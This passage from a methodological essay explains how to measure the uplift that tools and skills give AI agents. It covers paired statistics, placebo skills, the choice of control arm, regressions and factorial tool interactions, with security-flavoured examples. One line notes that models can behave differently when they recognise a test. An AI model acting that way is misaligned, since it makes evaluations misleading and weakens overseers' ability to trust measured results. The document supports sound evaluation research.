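| Total | 18 | 22 | 40 |

The agent passes 27 of 40 tasks with the tool (67.5%) and 18 of 40 without it (45%), a gain of 22.5 percentage points. The normalized gain is 0.225 / 0.55, or 41%.

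To see how precise the gain is, give each task a difference *d*. It is +1 for the 12 tasks that pass only with the tool, −1 for the 3 that pass only without it, and 0 for the other 25. The average of *d* is (12 − 3) / 40 = 0.225, the same gain as before. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average:

15/40 − 0.225² = 0.375 − 0.051 = 0.324.

The standard error, which is how much the average would typically vary between samples of 40 tasks, is √(0.324 / 40) = 0.090, or about 9 percentage points.

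If the evaluator had kept only the two totals, without the task names, the arms would look like two unrelated samples, each with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its pass rate. The variance is 0.675 × 0.325 = 0.219 with the tool and 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.248 without it. The standard error is then √((0.219 + 0.248) / 40) = 0.108, or about 11 points.

Miller gives the general relation between the two calculations:

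paired variance = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B.

The covariance measures how much the two arms tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. If the results were unrelated, we would expect about 12 tasks to pass in both arms. Here 15 do, because some tasks are easy. Pairing subtracts this shared difficulty and only requires keeping the task names. With different tasks in each arm, the evaluator would need about 58 tasks per arm to reach the same precision.

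Using 1.96 standard errors on either side, the paired 95% interval runs from about 5 to 40 points. This assumes the average follows a bell curve, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against for fewer than a few hundred data points. McNemar's test is a simple alternative for pass-or-fail results. It uses only the 15 tasks where the arms disagree. If the tool made no difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favor either arm, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3, in either direction, would then be 3.5%. The tool probably helps, but the size of its effect remains very uncertain.

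### Why more runs don't replace more tasks

Running the agent again is usually easier than writing another task, but repeating one task gives little evidence about others. In *SkillsBench*, skills raised the pass rate on one task, about replaying a model's cache, from 1.9% to 94.4%. An evaluator who ran only that task a thousand times would find a gain of about 92 points with a tiny standard error, and that estimate would be badly wrong for nearly all the other tasks. The ablation in *PithTrain* is a milder case. Skills cut the number of steps the agent took by 70% on one task and 52% on another, with three runs per condition, which is useful evidence about those tasks but only weakly supports conclusions about others.

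The measured gain contains two kinds of luck: which tasks the evaluator happened to choose, and how the agent happened to perform on each one. For *N* tasks with *R* runs per arm,

variance of the average gain = (*B* + *W*/*R*) / *N*,

where *B* is the variance of the tool's true effect from task to task and *W* is the variance from run to run, added over both arms. More runs shrink only the *W* term. More tasks shrink both.

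In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the corresponding quantities for ordinary benchmark scores. They gave 99 recent programming problems to 16 models, with two prompts and five runs per prompt. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. Repeats added little because, on average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. For the median model, adding about 34 problems, each run once, would have narrowed the interval as much as repeating the original 99 infinitely many times.

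Repeated runs probably help more in a tool ablation than in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, which used single answers at a low temperature rather than long agent runs with many chances to go wrong. Pairing also removes the variation in task difficulty that both arms share, so run-to-run noise makes up more of the remaining variance. In an example by Miller, where the tasks' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, repetition can remove up to two thirds of the variance of a score, and the remaining third comes from the choice of tasks.

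The worst mistake is to count 40 tasks with five runs each as 200 independent results. In Zhou and colleagues' data, pooling runs this way made the intervals about half as wide as they should be for a claim about new problems. Near-duplicate tasks also make intervals too narrow, because ten versions of the same login puzzle provide less information than ten separate tasks. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

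### Tasks that get worse

In the invented example, the agent gained 12 tasks with the tool and lost 3, but the net gain of 9 doesn't show those losses. The normalized gain of 41% doesn't show them either, since it is 9 divided by the 22 tasks that failed without the tool.

In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) ran three agents on 486 office tasks: 94 questions about US Treasury documents and 392 spreadsheet edits. Each agent worked without skills and then with each of three skill libraries, for a total of 5,832 runs. Adding a library turned a failure into a pass 553 times and a pass into a failure 324 times. The second kind of change, which they call a regression, cancelled 59% of the gains. In both task sets, every library broke at least two tasks for every agent. In one case, a library fixed 45 spreadsheet tasks and broke 41, so the pass rate rose by only one percentage point.

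An automated process wrote the skills after analyzing the agents' failures on these same tasks, an advantage that *SkillsBench* tries to rule out. The skills still caused errors. One Treasury question asked for the difference between public-works spending in 1934 and in 1946. Without skills, the agent found 549 and 407 and correctly answered 142. With skills, it followed instructions for navigating the documents, wrongly took 949 as the first figure, and subtracted correctly to get 542. Tank and Nama attribute 59 of the 81 regressions on Treasury questions to skills leading the agent to the wrong input in this way, although a single author classified them.

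The ranking of libraries can also depend on whether one counts gains or losses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 10, 11 and 12 Treasury questions with the three libraries but lost 2, 4 and 7, respectively, so the library with the fewest gains had the best net result.

The figure of 324 almost certainly overstates how many tasks skills broke, because Tank and Nama ran each task only once per condition. If an agent solves a task half the time, with or without skills, one run in each arm will show a gain a quarter of the time and a regression another quarter. Their data suggest this happened often. GPT-5.4-mini opened a skill on at most 1% of the spreadsheet tasks, yet each library appeared to fix 28 to 30 of them and break 23 to 27. The short skill descriptions that the agent always sees may have had some influence, but the nearly equal numbers of gains and losses suggest mostly chance. Chance also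 inflates the 553 gains, but it affects the net figure of 229 much less because chance gains and losses tend to cancel.

An evaluator needs repeated runs here. If the agent passes a task five times out of five without the tool and never with it, the tool is very likely causing the failures. Li and colleagues found 13 tasks in *SkillsBench* with a lower average pass rate when skills were available. But the largest drop was 7.4 points, a net loss of four passes in 54 runs, so some of these drops may be due to chance.

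Real regressions matter more to a company that installs a skill for its customers than to an attacker, who can switch the skill off when it gets in the way. In the 40-task example, the agent solves 27 tasks with the tool and 30 in at least one of the two arms, though part of that difference is just the benefit of a second attempt. Readers can work out both numbers if the evaluator publishes all four cells of the table, but not from the net gain alone.

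### Blinding the checker but not the agent

Active Site kept most of its staff from knowing who had AI. Two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected the samples, and the team mixed samples from both arms before testing them. The participants knew whether they had AI.

An ablation can get the same protection when runs are scored. A test program applies the same rules to every run, regardless of arm. If a person or another AI model grades the runs, the evaluator should provide only the finished work, because the record of the run would show the agent calling the tool.

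Blind scoring can still favor one arm if the checker makes mistakes. The spreadsheet checker that Tank and Nama used could not calculate some Excel functions. In one lookup task, the agent wrote a correct formula in both arms, but with skills it used a newer function, and the checker marked all nine cells wrong. When the researchers rescored 663 failed results containing formulas in a full spreadsheet program, 226 (34%) were correct. All 663 came from the arms with skills, so we cannot compare the corrected pass rates with the original baseline, which probably contained similar errors.

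Nobody can hide a tool from an agent that is supposed to call it. The list of tool and skill descriptions can change what the model does even when it opens none of them. On a Treasury question about an average customs-duty rate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 37.7% without skills but answered 38.8% with each of the three skill libraries, although it opened no skill in any of those runs. Tank and Nama link the change to the words "revised" and "customs" in two of the skill descriptions. They recommend a third arm that has the descriptions but not the skills.

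A drug trial would deal with this by giving the control group a sugar pill. The nearest equivalent is a placebo skill, which is an irrelevant skill of similar length. It matches the amount of added text, but the model can still read what the skill is about. Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test, and pairing cancels that effect only if it is equally strong in both arms.

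## Which control arm answers which question

An evaluator can put things other than a placebo skill in the control arm, and drug trials offer a similar choice. The US FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) lists four kinds of control treatment: a placebo, no treatment, a different dose of the same drug, and a different drug.

Suppose a security company has written a skill for finding flaws in web applications. The company plants one flaw in each of 100 practice applications, and an agent with a shell, web search and the new skill finds 55 of the flaws. The company then runs four control arms on the same applications.

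| Control arm | Flaws found | Apparent gain from the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model, which reads the code and replies in text | 10% | 45 points |
| Agent with a shell and web search | 40% | 15 points |
| The same agent with an irrelevant skill about formatting invoices | 39% | 16 points |
| The same agent with an existing flaw scanner | 48% | 7 points |

Every subtraction is correct, but the results differ because "without the skill" describes four different agents. The company's sales department could advertise a gain of 45 points, while a competitor could report a gain of 7.

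### Five candidates

**The bare model** has no tools. Comparing it with the full agent shows what the tools and the skill add together, which is useful to a company deciding whether to turn a chatbot into an agent. The comparison is a poor measure of the skill, because the shell and web search alone account for 30 of the 45 points. The baseline may also include hidden instructions. İşcan (2026) notes in *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* that the software around an agent can add them, which would make a new skill's benefit look smaller.

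**The agent with ordinary tools** is what most customers already run, so they can use the 15-point gain to judge whether the skill is worth installing. *Specific barriers to the conduct of randomised clinical trials on medical devices* describes the medical counterpart, in which both groups get the standard treatment and one also gets the new treatment. This arm's main fault is that "ordinary" has no fixed meaning. One company's agents may have a browser and a package installer, while another's have only a shell. The same skill may add different amounts to each, so the evaluator has to list the tools.

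**The agent with a placebo skill** shows whether the new skill's content helps, or whether any text of that length would have done the same. Here the content adds 16 points. The one-point gap between the placebo and the plain agent is well within chance for 100 applications. Nobody would install an invoice skill to find security flaws, so this arm doesn't describe any agent in use. The placebo is also not a neutral baseline if its irrelevant text improves or worsens the model's performance, which can happen.

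**The agent with the best existing tool** shows a buyer whether the new skill is better than the scanner they already own. The answer depends on which existing tool the evaluator picks and how well they set it up. A tie would be hard to interpret. The FDA guidance warns that unless a trial could have told an effective drug from an ineffective one, a finding of "no worse than the existing drug" doesn't show that the new drug works. If the new skill had also found 48% of the flaws, the company would need the 40% result from the plain agent to know that both products helped.

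The choice of control arm also depends on whether the customer would replace the scanner with the skill or use both. The 7-point difference is between an agent with only the skill and one with only the scanner. A customer who would keep the scanner needs to compare the scanner alone with the scanner plus the skill. That gain could be larger or smaller than 7 points, depending on how much the skill and the scanner overlap.

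**The agent that may write its own substitute** is the right comparison for someone considering withholding a skill. An agent with a shell can always write programs, so this arm differs from the ordinary-tools arm only if the evaluator gives the agent time, or an instruction, to prepare a replacement. Its weakness is that the baseline changes, because a better model or more preparation time produces a better substitute. In *SkillsBench*, however, agents that wrote their own skills did worse than agents with none.

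*Agent Skills Matter* (2026) uses roughly this kind of control. The skill stays installed, but the prompt forbids the agent to open or rely on it, and says that doing so fails the experimental condition even if the task succeeds. The agent may write its own code in the working folder. Leaving the skill installed keeps the files identical in both arms, but the prompt tells the control agent that it is in an experiment, and the control works only if the agent obeys. Deleting the skill's folder is safer when the evaluator can do it.

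### How close ordinary tools come to the internet-only arm

Human uplift trials usually give the control group the internet but no AI. The closest equivalent seems to be an agent with a shell and web search, because both control arms have the general-purpose resources that nearly everyone has and lack the specialized tool under test. The other candidates fit less well. A bare model resembles a novice with no books or computer, and an agent with an existing scanner resembles a control group with an older chatbot.

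Deleting one skill but leaving web search on does not fully reproduce the internet-only arm, because the agent may be able to download a similar skill. Hong and colleagues blocked every known AI tool in their laboratory trial, including those they were not testing. To match that arm, an evaluator would have to block the whole category, including the sites that distribute skills.

An agent may also be able to build the tool it was denied. With a shell, it may write a working flaw scanner in a few minutes, while a novice with a search engine cannot build a chatbot in eight weeks. An agent's control arm can therefore come much closer to the treatment than a person's can, even with skill sites blocked.

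The ordinary-tools arm is still the closest of the five to the internet-only arm, as long as the evaluator blocks substitutes of the same kind and publishes a list of them. But a small uplift in an agent ablation may mean that the agent made its own version of the skill, which has no real counterpart in the internet-only arm.

### What happens when the skill is irrelevant

Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, use a placebo to split a skill's effect in two:

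total effect = result with the skill − result with no skill

length effect = result with the placebo − result with no skill

content effect = result with the skill − result with the placebo.

The length and content effects add up to the total. For the invented flaw-finding skill, 15 = −1 + 16.

Yang and Fan tested 31 public web-development skills on 50 projects, each a chain of 20 tasks, and allowed two attempts per task. They paired each skill only with projects that used the software it covered, which gave 117 pairs. As a placebo, they used a skill that was within 5% of the real one's length but meant for other projects. The table shows the change in pass rate, in percentage points.

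| Model | Total | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

The average effect was negative for all four models, but the placebo results suggest the reasons differed. Sonnet and Qwen did worse with any long block of text, while GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek handled the length and seem to have followed unhelpful advice. The evidence about length is stronger, because the confidence intervals for Sonnet's and Qwen's length losses exclude zero. The content losses are only about a point, and Sonnet's baseline alone varied by 4.4 points between repetitions. Some of the length losses may also have come from advice about the wrong software, because the placebos were themselves web-development skills.

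Some skills clearly helped, though these averages don't show it. In one project, Sonnet had to build a "pull to refresh" feature, and it failed at the first task because it created an empty box that the test program could not detect. It scored 0% both without a skill and with the placebo. It scored 18% with a skill that included advice to put text in such boxes and make them explicitly visible.

In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, Huang (2026) used a placebo further from the subject. It gave instructions for organizing office supplies, laid out like the real skills and within 1% of their length. Nine model configurations attempted 56 data-science tasks. They passed 67.5% with the full skills, 66.9% with the placebo and 68.3% with no skill. The full skills beat the placebo by 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.2 to +3.4.

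That result rules out a large average benefit from these particular skills, but it is weak evidence about skills in general. An AI model wrote the tested skills without human editing, and the models under test had to answer in a single reply without running code. Without a skill, models passed 28 of the 56 tasks more than 80% of the time and 11 less than 30% of the time, so only 17 tasks had much room to show a difference. Huang also had no arm with an expert-written skill, and acknowledges that nobody can tell whether the test would have detected a benefit from a good one.

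The placebo is most informative on the data-preparation tasks, where Huang suspects that the skill's generic advice conflicted with the instructions. One task called for replacing missing ages with the median, but the skill's notes recommended copying the previous value, and the model followed the notes. The pass rate on these tasks was 57.1% with no skill and 50.8% with the full skill, but it also fell to 52.4% with the office-supply placebo, which contained no conflicting advice. If the placebo's drop is not due to chance, conflicting advice explains only a small part of the full skill's drop.

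*SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) included the placebo arm that Huang's study lacked. Four models worked on programming and data tasks with no skill, with three skills found by a keyword search of the paper's own library of 216,938, and with a placebo of three fixed, irrelevant skills of similar length. The retrieved skills did not beat the placebo for any model. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model to attempt the whole pool of about 2,000 tasks, passed 87% with no skill, 83% with retrieved skills and 84% with the placebo. The other three models already passed 93% to 96% with no skill.

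Sha and colleagues then wrote 260 tasks that depended on made-up rules, such as an invented way of calculating a checksum, and explained each rule only in a matching skill. Models scored 0% with no skill, with the placebo and with retrieved skills, but 72% to 100% with the right skill. In a third test, 18 tasks required specific figures, such as doses, that appeared in real skills from the library. The right skill raised scores from 0% to between 61% and 78%, but the keyword search never helped, even though the library contained the answers.

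These tests show that models read and use a skill that contains information they don't have. They don't show how often a real task needs such a skill, because the design guaranteed a baseline of about zero. Much of the second and third tests consists of looking up an answer, which the rules of *SkillsBench* are meant to prevent. Sha and colleagues conclude that a skill helps only where the model lacks the knowledge. That is plausible, but they never gave models an ideal skill on the ordinary tasks. The only relevant skills there came from a search that had failed to find the right document in the third test.

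A placebo can also help almost as much as the skill being tested. İşcan tested a skill that tells a model to follow the philosopher Karl Popper by treating its program as a conjecture and trying to refute it. The placebo was general advice on good programming, and another control kept the skill's headings but deleted the instructions under them. A very small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, made eight attempts at each of 164 problems. It solved 34.8% of the problems at least once with no skill, 54.3% with the placebo, and 56.7% with either the headings alone or the full skill.

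The Popper skill added 22 points over no skill and 2.4 points over the placebo, with an interval from −4.3 to +9.2 for the placebo comparison. Because the placebo consisted of relevant advice, that comparison measures what Popper adds to ordinary good practice, a harder test than a comparison with irrelevant instructions about office supplies. With the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, all four arms scored between 95% and 97%, which left almost no room for a difference. Evaluators who report a placebo result should publish the placebo's text, because "similar length" doesn't tell readers what the treatment was compared with.

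Irrelevant skills can also slightly lower an agent's pass rate. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), some agents could find only general-purpose skills, none written for their tasks. Kimi's pass rate fell from 21.8% to 19.8% and Qwen's from 20.5% to 19.7%, while Claude's stayed 3 points above its baseline.

In *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) rewrote the official skills for 30 *SkillsBench* tasks in four formats, ranging from general principles to step-by-step checklists. Compared with no skill, the original and rewritten versions raised GPT-5.5's pass rate by 27 to 36 points and DeepSeek V4-Flash's by 18 to 26. The differences between versions were much smaller. GPT-5.5 scored 0.7 points higher with checklists than with principles, and DeepSeek scored 6.7 points lower, but both intervals include zero. Adding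 a worked example raised pass rates by about one point. With 30 tasks, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 8 to 16 points, so presentation may still have a smaller effect.

Xu and Wu had no placebo arm, so they cannot strictly separate the effect of the skills' content from the effect of adding text. This probably matters little for gains of 18 points or more, because irrelevant or generic text in these studies moved a model's average pass rate by at most about 3.5 points in either direction, except with İşcan's tiny model. A placebo is most useful when the claimed effect is only a few points, or when the model is weak enough to benefit from almost any structure.

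### Isolating the skill or imitating real use

A placebo arm is the cleanest control because little differs between the two arms except the skill's content. Drug researchers value placebos for the same reason. *Considerations of trial design and conduct in behavioral interventions* explains that when both groups take a pill and get the same attention from staff, researchers can isolate the drug's effect. A comparison with a placebo also stays current longer. If a competitor releases a better scanner next month, the 7-point gain over the old scanner is out of date, but the 16-point gain over the placebo still holds for the same agent.

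A clean control also makes it harder for the evaluator to get a convenient result by choosing the comparison. A developer who wants a dangerous skill to look harmless could fill the control arm with powerful tools, report a small uplift and call the comparison realistic. A developer who wants to sell the skill could compare it with an outdated rival to make the uplift look larger.

A control should be realistic because somebody has to act on the result. *Early technology review* describes advisers who recommended changing the comparator in a planned medical trial to match current practice, because the original comparison would have been of no use to health professionals and payers. Agent evaluations can have the same problem. In Yang and Fan's study, the content of the skills seems to have raised Qwen's score by 1.2 points, while their length seems to have lowered it by 3.5. A developer who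 installs one of those skills as written gets both effects, so the relevant number is the net loss of 2.3 points. The content effect matters to the skill's author, who could try to shorten the text while keeping the advice.

Realism should therefore take priority when the result will decide whether to install, buy, publish or withhold something. The evaluator can limit manipulation by fixing the control tools before the first run and reporting the control arm's score. A clean control is better for finding out why a skill works and for improving it.

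### A review of what these studies measure

*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, September 2026) is a critical review that examines the designs of 35 studies of tools and skills in detail. Its main criticism is that papers use the same words for different comparisons. One author selected the studies to illustrate problems of method, so the review cannot show how common those problems are.

Zhang separates five levels that a study can measure: whether the agent sees a skill listed, whether a search retrieves it, whether the agent loads it, whether the agent follows it, and whether the task succeeds. Measuring one level doesn't by itself show what happens at the next. The levels also don't form a strict chain, because a skill's description can change an agent's behavior even if the agent never opens the skill.

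The review then describes each design by six features: what differs between the arms, which tasks the result covers, which outcome counts, what limits apply to spending, how the study summarizes the results, and which assumptions would make the summary a causal effect. From these Zhang derives a table of eleven quantities that studies report or could report. Three are especially relevant to the choice of control arm:

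- A **total effect** compares an agent that has a component with one that doesn't. It tells a developer whether to switch the component on.
- A **component-swap effect** compares one version of a component with another. It tells a developer which to use, but not whether either is better than nothing.
- A **budget-constrained comparison** gives both arms the same spending limit and shows which is the better use of the money.

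Many of Zhang's criticisms concern conclusions that the comparison doesn't support. Studies of skill retrieval often replace a weak search method with a better one and report higher success, but the agent could still do worse with either method than with no skills at all. *SkillsBench* includes an arm without skills, but the skills it supplies in the comparison are hand-picked for each task, so its result doesn't directly show whether skills help an agent that has to search a large library.

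Researchers can also overestimate a skill's effect if they look only at the runs in which the agent used it. Suppose the skill does nothing and every run has a 50% chance of success, but the agent happens to retrieve the skill in exactly the runs that succeed. Those runs have a 100% success rate, while independent control runs on the same tasks average 50%, so the skill appears to add 50 percentage points. Running both arms on the same tasks doesn't remove this bias, because the selection happens during the treated run. Zhang raises this problem about a study by Cho and Park, who had themselves warned that their measure was not an unbiased causal effect.

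Chance inflated the number of regressions that Tank and Nama counted from single runs, and Zhang shows that a few repetitions don't solve the problem. If both arms succeed half the time on every task and each arm gets three runs, the skill will appear to make about 34% of tasks worse even though it makes none worse. Testing more tasks makes this figure more stable but doesn't correct it. Zhang recommends calculating a range for each task, then reporting the share of tasks that are confidently worse and the share that are possibly worse. None of the studies in the review did this.

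A tool may also raise an agent's success rate only because the agent runs longer with it. Hajimiri and colleagues compared web agents that had added memory or skills with a plain agent that got 15 steps per task instead of 10 and shortened descriptions of web pages. The plain agent often did as well or better. Zhang points out that this control changed two things at once and matched the budgets only approximately. The result also doesn't invalidate the original gains, because a skill that makes an agent run longer and succeed more often has a real total effect, even if a plain agent might have done as well by running that long.

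The five control arms fit this classification fairly well. The ordinary-tools arm gives the total effect of a skill, the bare model gives the total effect of a whole toolset, and the best existing tool gives a component swap. The placebo comparison fits only as a swap of one skill for another, but its purpose is to separate the effect of a skill's content from the effect of its length, which none of the eleven quantities in Zhang's table does.

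The review also shows that the list lacks two arms. The first gives the control agent ordinary tools and a matching budget, so it can use whatever the skill would have used for extra steps or attempts. The second gives the agent the skill's description but not the skill. Cho and Park proposed such an arm, and Zhang wants benchmarks to include it as standard. A placebo doesn't replace it, because a placebo has a different description.

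Control agents that write their own substitute for a missing skill are harder to classify. Following guidance for drug trials, Zhang asks researchers to say in advance how they will treat events that disrupt the planned comparison, such as an agent loading a skill and ignoring it, or running out of budget. That list should also include control runs in which the agent builds its own version of the missing skill. Evaluators should count these runs as normal if they want to measure the effect of withholding the skill, but try to prevent them if they want to measure the effect of the skill's content.

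### Choosing from the decision

For trials of health-related behavior, Freedland (2019), in *The selection of comparators for randomized controlled trials of health-related behavioral interventions*, reports the advice of an expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health. The best comparator is the one that serves the trial's main purpose, once researchers have considered its limitations and the obstacles to using it. For agents, a more concrete rule follows from the same idea: **the control arm should be the agent that will exist if the decision goes the other way.**

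| Decision | What the agent will have if the answer is no | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Give a chatbot tools and skills | No tools | Bare model |
| Install a new skill | Its present tools | Ordinary tools |
| Replace the current scanner | The current scanner | Best existing tool |
| Withhold a hacking skill from the public | Whatever attackers can find or write | Best public tools, with time to write a substitute |
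| Pay the skill's running costs | The same money for longer runs | Ordinary tools with a matching budget |

The table omits the placebo, a page on an unrelated topic such as office supplies, because nobody would use one in place of a skill. A placebo arm belongs in a study that makes a claim about the skill's content, or whose results will be used to decide whether to rewrite, shorten or drop the skill.

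The row about withholding a skill combines two of the arms and is the hardest to set up. If the security company keeps its flaw-finding skill private, attackers will still have the public scanner, so the skill would add at most a few points to what they can already get (7 if they would use it in place of the scanner). The 15-point figure would overstate what secrecy achieves, except against an attacker who doesn't know the scanner exists.

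One control arm is enough when there is a single decision and a clear alternative to it. A second control arm is worth adding in three situations.

When the people affected start from different positions, no single control describes them all. Some of the security company's customers own a scanner and others don't. A safety evaluator faces the same difficulty with novice and experienced attackers.

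A study may also claim both that a skill helps and that its advice is the reason. The ordinary-tools arm tests the first claim and the placebo arm tests the second. Yang and Fan want all skill benchmarks to include a length-matched control as a minimum standard. That seems too strict when the study is only meant to help someone decide whether to install a skill with a 30-point benefit, but reasonable when it is meant to explain a difference of two or three points.

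Finally, an evaluator who plans to rely on finding no effect, for instance to argue that a skill is safe to publish, needs an extra arm with a skill already known to help on the same tasks. If the known skill raises the score and the new one doesn't, the null result is evidence that the new skill doesn't help on those tasks. If neither raises it, the tasks may be too easy or too hard to show an effect. Sha and colleagues included such an arm but ran it on separate tasks, so it could not show whether their main test was sensitive enough.

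A closer control arm also needs more tasks because the difference to detect is smaller. With the per-task variance of 0.324 from the earlier 40-task example, a 15-point gain equals two standard errors at about 58 tasks, but a 7-point gain needs about 265. The security company's 100 practice applications would probably be enough to show that the skill beats a plain agent, but not that it beats the scanner.

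Whichever control arm the evaluator chooses, readers need to know what it received in practice. *Control intervention design for preclinical and clinical trials*, a paper on stroke research, recommends that researchers describe both the control they planned and the one they delivered. For an agent, that means publishing the list of permitted tools and a record of what the agent called, downloaded and wrote during the control runs.

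## Tools that overlap or depend on each other

The list of permitted tools also matters because the effect of one tool depends on which others the agent has. A human uplift trial has one treatment, access to AI, but an agent may have a dozen tools, any of which could be the treatment. Jarmak gives the example of a retrieval tool that helps only when a summarizer shortens its output. Removing retrieval lowers the agent's score if the agent has the summarizer, and otherwise makes no difference.

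A two-arm comparison measures a tool's effect alongside one fixed set of other tools. The evaluator needs four arms to learn how two tools affect each other.

### Two tools that do the same job

An agent that breaks into practice computers might have two ways to look up known flaws, a database and a web search tool. In a factorial design, the evaluator runs the agent with neither tool, each tool alone, and both, and records the share of computers it breaks into.

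| | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Without the database | 20% | 50% |
| With the database | 50% | 55% |

Removing both tools lowers the full agent's score by 35 points, but removing either one alone lowers it by only 5, because the remaining tool makes up for most of the loss. Adding the database to an agent with neither tool raises the score by 30. A reader who saw only the separate ablations might add the two losses and conclude that the tools together contribute about 10 points instead of 35.

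The interaction measures how far the tools are from simply adding up:

55 − 50 − 50 + 20 = −25 points.

If the two gains of 30 had added up, the agent with both tools would have reached 80%.

One way to summarize the table is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a payoff among cooperating players. It averages a tool's gain over every order in which someone could add the tools. The database gains 30 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is (30 + 5) / 2 = 17.5. Web search also gets 17.5, and the two values add up to the full 35. Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, applies the general formula to an agent's tools:

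*φᵢ* = sum over all sets *S* without tool *i* of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ].

Here *n* is the number of tools, |*S*| is the number of tools in the set *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the agent's score with that set. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tools in *S* come before tool *i*.

The Shapley value is useful for ranking many tools or sharing out credit, because it divides the whole total among them. It is less useful for decisions, because no change to this agent's tools would move its score by 17.5 points. An evaluator deciding whether to withhold the database from attackers who have web search needs the 5-point figure, while an evaluator whose attackers have neither tool needs the 30-point figure.

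### Two tools that work only together

An agent may have two tools that are useful only together, such as one that copies a computer's encrypted password file and another that cracks the passwords in it.

| | Database and web search | Password copier and cracker |
|---|---|---|
| Success with neither tool | 20% | 20% |
| Success with either one alone | 50% | 20% |
| Success with both | 55% | 55% |
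| Cost of removing one | 5 points | 35 points |
| Gain from adding one first | 30 points | 0 points |
| Cost of removing both | 35 points | 35 points |
| Interaction | −25 points | +35 points |
| Shapley value of each tool | 17.5 points | 17.5 points |

The Shapley values are identical, but the practical advice is the opposite. Withholding the password cracker alone removes the whole 35-point gain, while withholding the database alone removes almost nothing. Evaluators who publish Shapley values should therefore also publish the success rates behind them.

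The losses from removing each password tool alone add up to 70 points, twice what the two tools contribute together. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) reports similar errors in real skills. When parts of a skill were deleted one at a time, the sum of the losses often had the wrong sign or was several times the skill's actual gain.

### A compiler that makes search redundant

Real tools overlap too. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026) had an agent translate 400 graduate-level theorems into Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. They tested all eight combinations of three tools: a compiler that reports errors, a search tool that looks up names in Lean's library, and a specialized model that supplies a draft. A translation counted as a success if it compiled and two AI judges found that it kept the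 theorem's meaning.

Adding search raised the success rate from 19.75% to 33% when the agent had no other tools, but only from 61.25% to 62% when it already had the compiler. Both tools rely on the same installation of Lean, and the compiler's error messages probably contain much of what search would have found. Search still reduced the agent's compiler calls by about 30%.

In the arm with no tools, the model could reply only once, while in the other arms it could work in several steps, so some of the 13.25-point gain may come from the extra steps. But search also added 11.5 points when both arms had the drafting model and therefore several steps, so most of the overlap between search and the compiler seems to be real.

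### CTIFoundry: tools that need instructions

CTIFoundry is a system for agents that investigate cyber threats. It has seven "typed" tools, each with one defined job, such as fetching a record or following an official link between two catalogues of threats, and three skills that explain how to conduct an investigation. *CTIFoundry* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools and skills separately and together on 691 questions from nine tasks. In the arms without typed tools, the agent had a shell and the same material as plain files.

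The scores below are for GPT-5.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ATD and ESD tasks require linking an entry in one catalogue to its counterpart in another. ATA and VCA require matching a written description to catalogue entries.

| | Neither | Skills only | Typed tools only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine tasks | 0.610 | 0.672 | 0.746 | 0.829 |
| ATD | 0.317 | 0.350 | 0.600 | 1.000 |
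| ESD | 0.425 | 0.500 | 0.975 | 0.950 |
| ATA | 0.523 | 0.623 | 0.551 | 0.631 |
| VCA | 0.497 | 0.650 | 0.550 | 0.625 |

On average, skills alone add 0.062 and tools alone add 0.136, for a sum of 0.198, but the two together add 0.219. Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence that neither can replace the other. But the surplus of 0.021 depends on one task, ATD, where the interaction is 1.000 − 0.600 − 0.350 + 0.317 = +0.367. Over the other eight tasks, the average interaction is about −0.02, a slight overlap.

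The results differ by task. Scores on ATD and ESD both collapse when the agent loses its typed tools but keeps the skills. ATD scores also depend on the skills, while ESD scores are just as high without them. On ATA and VCA, the skills alone produce nearly all the gain from having both. On the three tasks that involve combining reports, all four arms score about the same.

The run records suggest why ATD needs both the skill and the typed tools. Without the skill, the agent tended to search the target catalogue directly and pick a plausible but wrong entry. The skill advises finding the source entry first and following its official link, which the typed tools provide a way to do. The skills-only arm is therefore a little unfair, because its instructions describe actions the agent had no ready-made tool for. A skill written for the shell, with commands for extracting the links from the files,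 might have scored higher and reduced the interaction.

### ScienceCUA: help that roughly adds up

ScienceCUA turns the manuals of scientific software into skills, which describe procedures, and references, which list commands and syntax rules. *Science CUA* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 168 tasks in six applications, using the model Grok-4.6. Without either, the agent's average success rate was 37.47%. Adding only the skills raised it to 40.09%, adding only the references raised it to 40.62%, and adding both raised it to 44.70%.

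The separate gains are 2.62 and 3.15 points, or 5.77 in total, and the joint gain is 7.23, so the interaction is +1.46 points. In a second harness, Grok Build, the four rates were 46.29%, 49.89%, 51.14% and 55.41%, and the interaction was only +0.67 points.

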